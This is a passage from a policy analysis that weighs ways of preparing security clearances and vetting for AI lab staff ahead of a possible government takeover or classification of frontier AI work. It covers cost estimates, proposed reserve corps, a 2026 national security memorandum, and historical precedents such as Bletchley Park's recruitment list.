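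Cleared researchers would be more useful at home, where they could escort Chinese inspectors around American labs and judge what was safe to show them. They might have less of this work if AI systems eventually did the inspecting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such systems could check a data center's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would leak less information than a human visit. They call the idea speculative, and both countries would still need a few people they trusted to check the software.

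## Which ways of preparing would work best?

Preparing the rules and paperwork without clearing anybody would probably give a lab most of the benefit of pre-clearing at about a tenth of the cost. Premise 4, that no cheaper step would do as well, therefore looks weak for a program covering a whole lab. It is more plausible for a program covering a few dozen people whose absence would stop everyone else's work.

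A government could also recruit a reserve of cleared volunteers, or help labs vet their staff without granting clearances. Both may be worth doing for other reasons, but neither would help much if a researcher's own work had just become secret.

### Planning without clearing anyone

A plan would let officials settle disputes in advance instead of while a lab's staff sat idle. It could start with a list of the jobs essential to a training run or a safety test, and the citizens able to do each one. A list organized by job goes out of date more slowly than a list of names. Drawing it up would also show a lab where it depends on a single foreign national and should train a deputy.

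People in those jobs could fill in the clearance questionnaire now and update it once a year. Opening a contractor's Top Secret case takes 20 days on average, and this would save only part of that time, but it takes little effort. Staff should keep the forms themselves, because a central file would be an obvious target for foreign hackers.

Extra staff on call at DCSA would save more time, especially if they included retired adjudicators as well as retired investigators, because applicants wait longer for adjudication than for investigation.

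Officials also need to decide what an interim clearance would let a lab employee see. One expert told LawAI that some agencies attach so many restrictions that the holder can do little useful work. If the NSA and a lab's cryptographers disagree about these restrictions, it would be much better to find out before anyone loses access to their work. For the same reason, agency heads could agree now on exceptions for foreign nationals.

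Congress could save the most time by preparing a clause that lets existing staff keep their access while investigators vet them, as the 1946 atomic energy law did. The clause could also include foreign nationals, whom ordinary clearance programs can't cover, but it would work only for restrictions that Congress itself imposed.

The earlier example of 1,000 citizens at one lab gives a rough idea of what a plan is worth, even without such a clause. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance the government suddenly requires clearances for all of them, that it gives no warning, and that a year of one person's access is worth $1 million. In the ordinary queue they would lose 665 person-years. With interim clearances for 700 people and priority handling for the other 300, they would lose 108. A plan that moved them from the slow route to the fast one would be worth

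0.10 × (665 − 108) × $1 million ≈ $56 million.

The plan itself might cost $2 million if ten people earning $300,000 a year worked on it for six months and 200 staff each spent ten hours on their questionnaires.

Once the plan exists, pre-clearing would save much less. Clearing all 1,000 people could recover the remaining 108 person-years, but only for the 64% who would still be useful after two years. The recovered time is worth about $7 million, while the program costs about $21 million.

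All of this assumes that officials would follow the plan. If they put everyone in the ordinary queue instead, pre-clearing would be worth about $43 million, twice what it costs. Pre-clearing breaks even when the chance that they follow the plan is about 60%, since 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 43 ≈ 21. Clearing a whole lab early is therefore insurance against a slow government, and it is worth buying if the chance is lower than that.

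It's hard to say whether 60% is too high. A president who wanted an AI project to succeed would have good reason to hurry. But the Commerce Department locked out Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 without waiting for a review by other agencies, and officials in that much of a hurry may not consult the plan.

DCSA could test whether the government's 75-day target is realistic by putting the next 50 lab employees who need Top Secret clearances for existing contracts through its priority service. At $499 extra per person, this would cost about $25,000, and it wouldn't increase the number of cleared people.

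### Clearing a small core

Vetting a small core of staff now is a good addition to a plan because some people are worth far more than $1 million a year to a project. If only one person can restart a failed training run, even a 24-day wait for that person's interim clearance would be very expensive.

The core has to be larger than the number of essential jobs, because people leave. If 64% of names are still useful after two years, a job with one cleared person has a 64% chance of still having one. Two people raise that to 87% and three to 95%. It is much harder to keep every job covered at once. For a lab with 15 essential jobs, the chances are:

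| People cleared for each job | All 15 jobs covered after two years without updates | All 15 covered just before each yearly update |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 4% |
| Two | 12% | 54% |
| Three | 49% | 89% |

So a lab with 15 essential jobs should clear about 45 people and review the list every year. At $21,000 per person over two years, this would cost a little under $1 million, plus up to $200,000 to clear replacements for about nine people after the first year.

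These chances are somewhat optimistic because they assume that departures are independent, but close colleagues often leave together to start a company. A replacement would also wait about eight months in the ordinary vetting queue, so the lab should start replacing people as soon as they give notice.

Even so, vetting the core easily passes the test that the whole-lab program fails. With a 10% chance of being needed and an 89% chance of full coverage, it would have to prevent about $12 million of losses to be worthwhile. That is less than the cost of two days' computing at $10 million a day.

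The rule against pools of cleared employees is less of a problem for a group of 45, because a lab could get some of them cleared through real contract work and an agency could clear others as consultants. The group should include the people who test models for dangerous behavior.

A core group of cleared researchers can work alone only if the lab can separate the secret part of a project from the rest. Forty-five cleared researchers would make little progress if the training code and computing cluster became secret and the 300 engineers who maintain them had no clearance. A lab should find out whether it can make that separation before it chooses whom to nominate for clearance.

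### The Institute for Law & AI's reserve corps

In November 2025, LawAI proposed a reserve corps of cleared experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and government-funded research centers such as RAND and MITRE, along with independent researchers. Members would keep their ordinary jobs between emergencies.

The office running the corps would start the clearance process as soon as it decided to take someone on. LawAI thinks it prudent to clear members to Secret or Top Secret, even if they turn out not to need access to a particular secret, because nobody can predict the next crisis in detail. The case for pre-clearing lab staff is much the same, but an agency could more easily justify clearing its own reservists, whose role is to help in emergencies.

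When called up, members would become special government employees, a legal status for people an agency expects to work for it on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Someone who unexpectedly serves longer keeps the status for the rest of that period, but the agency then has to reconsider it.

Special government employee status matters mainly because of pay. Most federal employees may not accept a salary from anyone else for their government work, but special government employees may, so a lab could keep paying its engineer while she served. LawAI suggests that the government pay ordinary federal rates, or that Congress authorize a capped stipend or something more generous. It also wants employers to make up the difference where the law allows, including by letting employees keep earning stock.

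Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. LawAI therefore recommends regular exercises, perhaps twice a year and alongside big AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. If the corps had 200 members, and each gave up four days a year at $300 an hour, their time would cost about $3.8 million over two years. Vetting them would cost roughly another $4.2 million.

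Conflicts of interest may well be the biggest weakness. Federal criminal law bars all government employees, including special government employees, from participating substantially in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. If thieves stole a model from Google, the people who understand it best would be Google employees who own its shares, so they would need a waiver to help the government investigate. An Anthropic engineer could also have a conflict if the outcome would affect Anthropic's business.

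LawAI suggests granting waivers in particular cases and barring members from decisions that affect their employers. It also suggests paying some experts as contractors on retainer, with clearances arranged in advance. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff, though contractors may not direct federal employees or make the government's decisions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already signs similar contracts before disasters.

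The choice of agency could also affect who joins. LawAI considers the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Several researchers at frontier labs said they would be less likely to join a Homeland Security program because of its bureaucracy and the department's other work. Labs might also be reluctant to let their best engineers join, since they would probably want to keep them during the same crisis that led the government to seek them.

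LawAI's analysis leaves out non-citizens, so its corps offers nothing to a lab's foreign staff. LawAI acknowledges that non-citizens are a significant part of the country's AI talent and calls for more research on security clearances for them.

The corps is also a poor fit for a state project, because LawAI designed it for emergencies lasting days or weeks. A reservist who worked every weekday from January 1 would reach the 130-day limit around the start of July, when a project to build superintelligence might have barely started. The corps would also choose members for their skill in a crisis rather than their importance to a lab's next model.

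### The government's own reserve

The Trump administration has started on something similar. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum signed on June 5, 2026, told the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve by October 3. The White House described the members as "top non-governmental experts", and the memorandum gives little more detail. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* pointed out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the government would create the reserve, and that this raises questions about the terms on which the government could use companies' staff and proprietary knowledge.

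The first public details came from a draft recruitment site that OPM briefly published by accident on December 1, according to a Washington Sun report summarized in Wolfram (2026), *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*. The site invited private-sector technologists to advise the Defense Department in emergencies while keeping their jobs. They would probably become special government employees, as in LawAI's design, and would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with ethics officials.

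According to Wolfram, applicants must be US citizens with security clearances, but the summary doesn't make clear whether they must already have a clearance or whether OPM would sponsor successful applicants for one. If they must already have one, the reserve would only give the government a list of people whom another agency or contractor had already sponsored, and it wouldn't help lab researchers who have no clearance. If OPM would sponsor them, the reserve would become a small pre-clearing program.

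So the government can point to some progress for the October deadline, which required only a start, but it had no working reserve two months later. Critics quoted in the Washington Sun report doubt that a reserve would be enough. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists said the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. Part-time advisers need skilled officials to tell them what the problem is, and the administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs.

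### Earlier standby lists

Governments have kept lists of useful outsiders before. Three cases suggest that a list works best when it is short and somebody expects to use it soon.

Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, drew up the most successful list. In 1937 and 1938 its head, Alastair Denniston, quietly approached academics who could start work at once if war came. He later recalled that the Treasury had agreed to pay for 56 senior people and 30 young women who knew at least two of the necessary languages. University teachers who had broken codes in the First World War recommended many of the recruits, and the agency ran short courses to give recruits a rough idea of the work. Alan Turing attended one. He and another mathematician, Gordon Welchman, reported to Bletchley Park on September 4, 1939, the day after Britain declared war.

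The agency's vetting consisted largely of asking people it trusted. That would be a poor model for an AI lab, because the same circles at Cambridge also produced Soviet spies. One of them, John Cairncross, passed secrets from Bletchley to Moscow. But he arrived in 1942 and hadn't been on Denniston's list, so his case is weak evidence about the risks of recruiting in advance.

Denniston's list also had the wrong mix of skills. He had looked mainly for linguists, classicists and historians, and had found few of the mathematicians who were badly needed to break the German Enigma machine. Welchman partly filled the gap by recruiting friends and former students. Bletchley eventually employed around 9,000 people, so the list supplied some of its early leaders but hardly any of its workforce. If a state AI project grew quickly, a cleared core at an AI lab would likewise supply some of the early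 leaders but few of the staff.

The US government tried a far larger list in 1940, the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. Its staff, under the psychologist Leonard Carmichael, sent questionnaires to members of professional societies and put the answers on punched cards, so that an agency could ask for a metallurgist who read Russian. The roster eventually recorded the skills of several hundred thousand people. Whoever hired them was responsible for any security checks.

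It seems to have been more useful for filling large numbers of technical jobs than for finding leading scientists. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened its radar laboratory in late 1940, Ernest Lawrence and other senior physicists recruited many of the first staff by contacting people they knew. AI labs already know who their best people are, so a national catalog of AI skills would do little to prevent a lockout, though it might help officials who don't know whom to call.

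The third case shows what can happen when the emergency doesn't come. In 1956 President Eisenhower set up the National Defense Executive Reserve to fill key government posts with business executives and other civilians in a national emergency. By the time of GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983), few agencies were taking part, membership was low, and agencies varied in how they recruited. FEMA, which ran the program by then, had been trying to revive it but had only begun work on a training plan in 1982. The government seems never to have called up the reserve as a whole.

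Denniston's list had to last about two years, war was clearly coming, and the agency that drew up the list would also use it. The executive reserve belonged to many agencies and had to last for decades. An AI reserve might not have to wait as long, given how fast AI is improving, but it would still need an owner that expected to use it. Three cases can't prove much, and wartime patriotism made Denniston's job much easier.

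### Vetting without a clearance

A government could also help labs vet their staff without using security clearances. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose graduated checks. For the few people who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards, labs would adapt the government's clearance guidelines and use a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. Labs would also log employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs. Ordinary access logs would miss some leaks because they only record who opened which file, and a model can produce sensitive information that isn't in any file.

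Khawam and Schnabel note that the Security Level 5 Task Force also proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. Security Level 5, the highest level in the RAND study on protecting model weights, means security against the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants DCSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. More broadly, Nevo proposes developing security tools now so that the country could adopt them quickly, even if it doesn't use them all immediately.

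Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent. People who work unescorted in the protected parts of an American nuclear plant must pass checks on their identity, work history, credit and criminal record, as well as a psychological assessment. The plant's operator decides who gets access under federal rules, and supervisors watch for worrying behavior afterward. Workers don't need a clearance for this access, and foreign nationals can pass the checks. A similar system for AI labs would cover the whole staff, which pre-clearing can't do.

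NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form security partnerships with willing AI companies by October 3. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, among other things, so agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. No agency seems to have announced a vetting service for labs, although intelligence agencies might well keep one secret.

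Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep any sensitive intelligence about an employee to itself and send the lab only a recommendation. This would get around California's disclosure rules for investigative reports. They also want Congress to override such state rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

This arrangement could be unfair to an employee, especially if her name merely resembled a suspect's. Unlike someone refused a clearance, she might never learn that she lost her job because of a secret recommendation. Congress could require an independent appeal in the same law that overrides the state rules.

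This kind of vetting would be fairly cheap. Suppose a lab of 1,000 gave 750 people a quick screening, checked 200 more thoroughly and fully investigated 50. If these checks cost what DCSA charges for a foreign-connection screening, a Secret case and a Top Secret case respectively, the total would be about $515,000, not counting staff time.

It would save no time on its own after a classification decision. But if the government designed the checks for the top group to match its own investigations, and agreed in advance to accept the results, those people might skip much of the investigation, which now takes 97 days. They would still have to wait for adjudication.

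It would be more useful in a repeat of the June 2026 lockout. A lab that had already vetted its foreign staff and recorded who had access to what could give the Commerce Department that information on the first day. Some staff might still need export licenses. No general exemption covers Chinese nationals, each application covers one person, and that person must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

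### The designs side by side

The figures in the table are for a lab with 1,000 technical staff, except those for the reserve, which has 200 members from across the country. The costs are rough estimates covering two years. "Commitment" means how far the preparation would push the government toward taking over or classifying the work.

| Design | Time saved | Money | Talent loss | Commitment | Signal to rivals |
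|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all technical staff | About eight months each if the government is slow, but little if it hurries. Foreign nationals gain nothing. | $21 million, because everyone needs a full investigation | Moderate, because staff would find it hard to refuse | Moderate, because the president would have to loosen the limits on clearances | Strong, because a change to those limits would probably become public |
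| Clear a core of 45 | A few weeks to eight months each, and more for the colleagues who depend on them | About $1.1 million, including replacements | Low, because people can decline | Low, though it makes narrow secrecy rules easier to impose | Weak, because labs with classified contracts already have cleared staff |
| Cleared reserve of 200 | Very little for labs, because members serve the government for short periods | About $8 million, half of it for time spent on exercises | Low, because members volunteer and keep their jobs | Low, because members go home after the emergency | Weak, because the reserve has a public purpose other than a state project |
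| Vetting without clearances | None after classification, unless the government accepts the results. It might shorten an export-control lockout. | About $0.5 million plus staff time, because most people get only a quick check | Low if the checks look at conduct, but higher if they penalize nationality | Low, though it brings labs closer to the intelligence agencies | Very weak, because any company with valuable secrets has reason to do it |
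| Planning only | About 200 days each on average if officials follow the plan, and none if they ignore it | About $2 million, because nobody is investigated until the need arises | Very low, because staff only fill in forms and foreign nationals learn where they stand | Low, because the plan can sit unused, though it would make a takeover less disruptive | Weak if the plan covers secrecy in general, but strong if a plan for a national project leaks |
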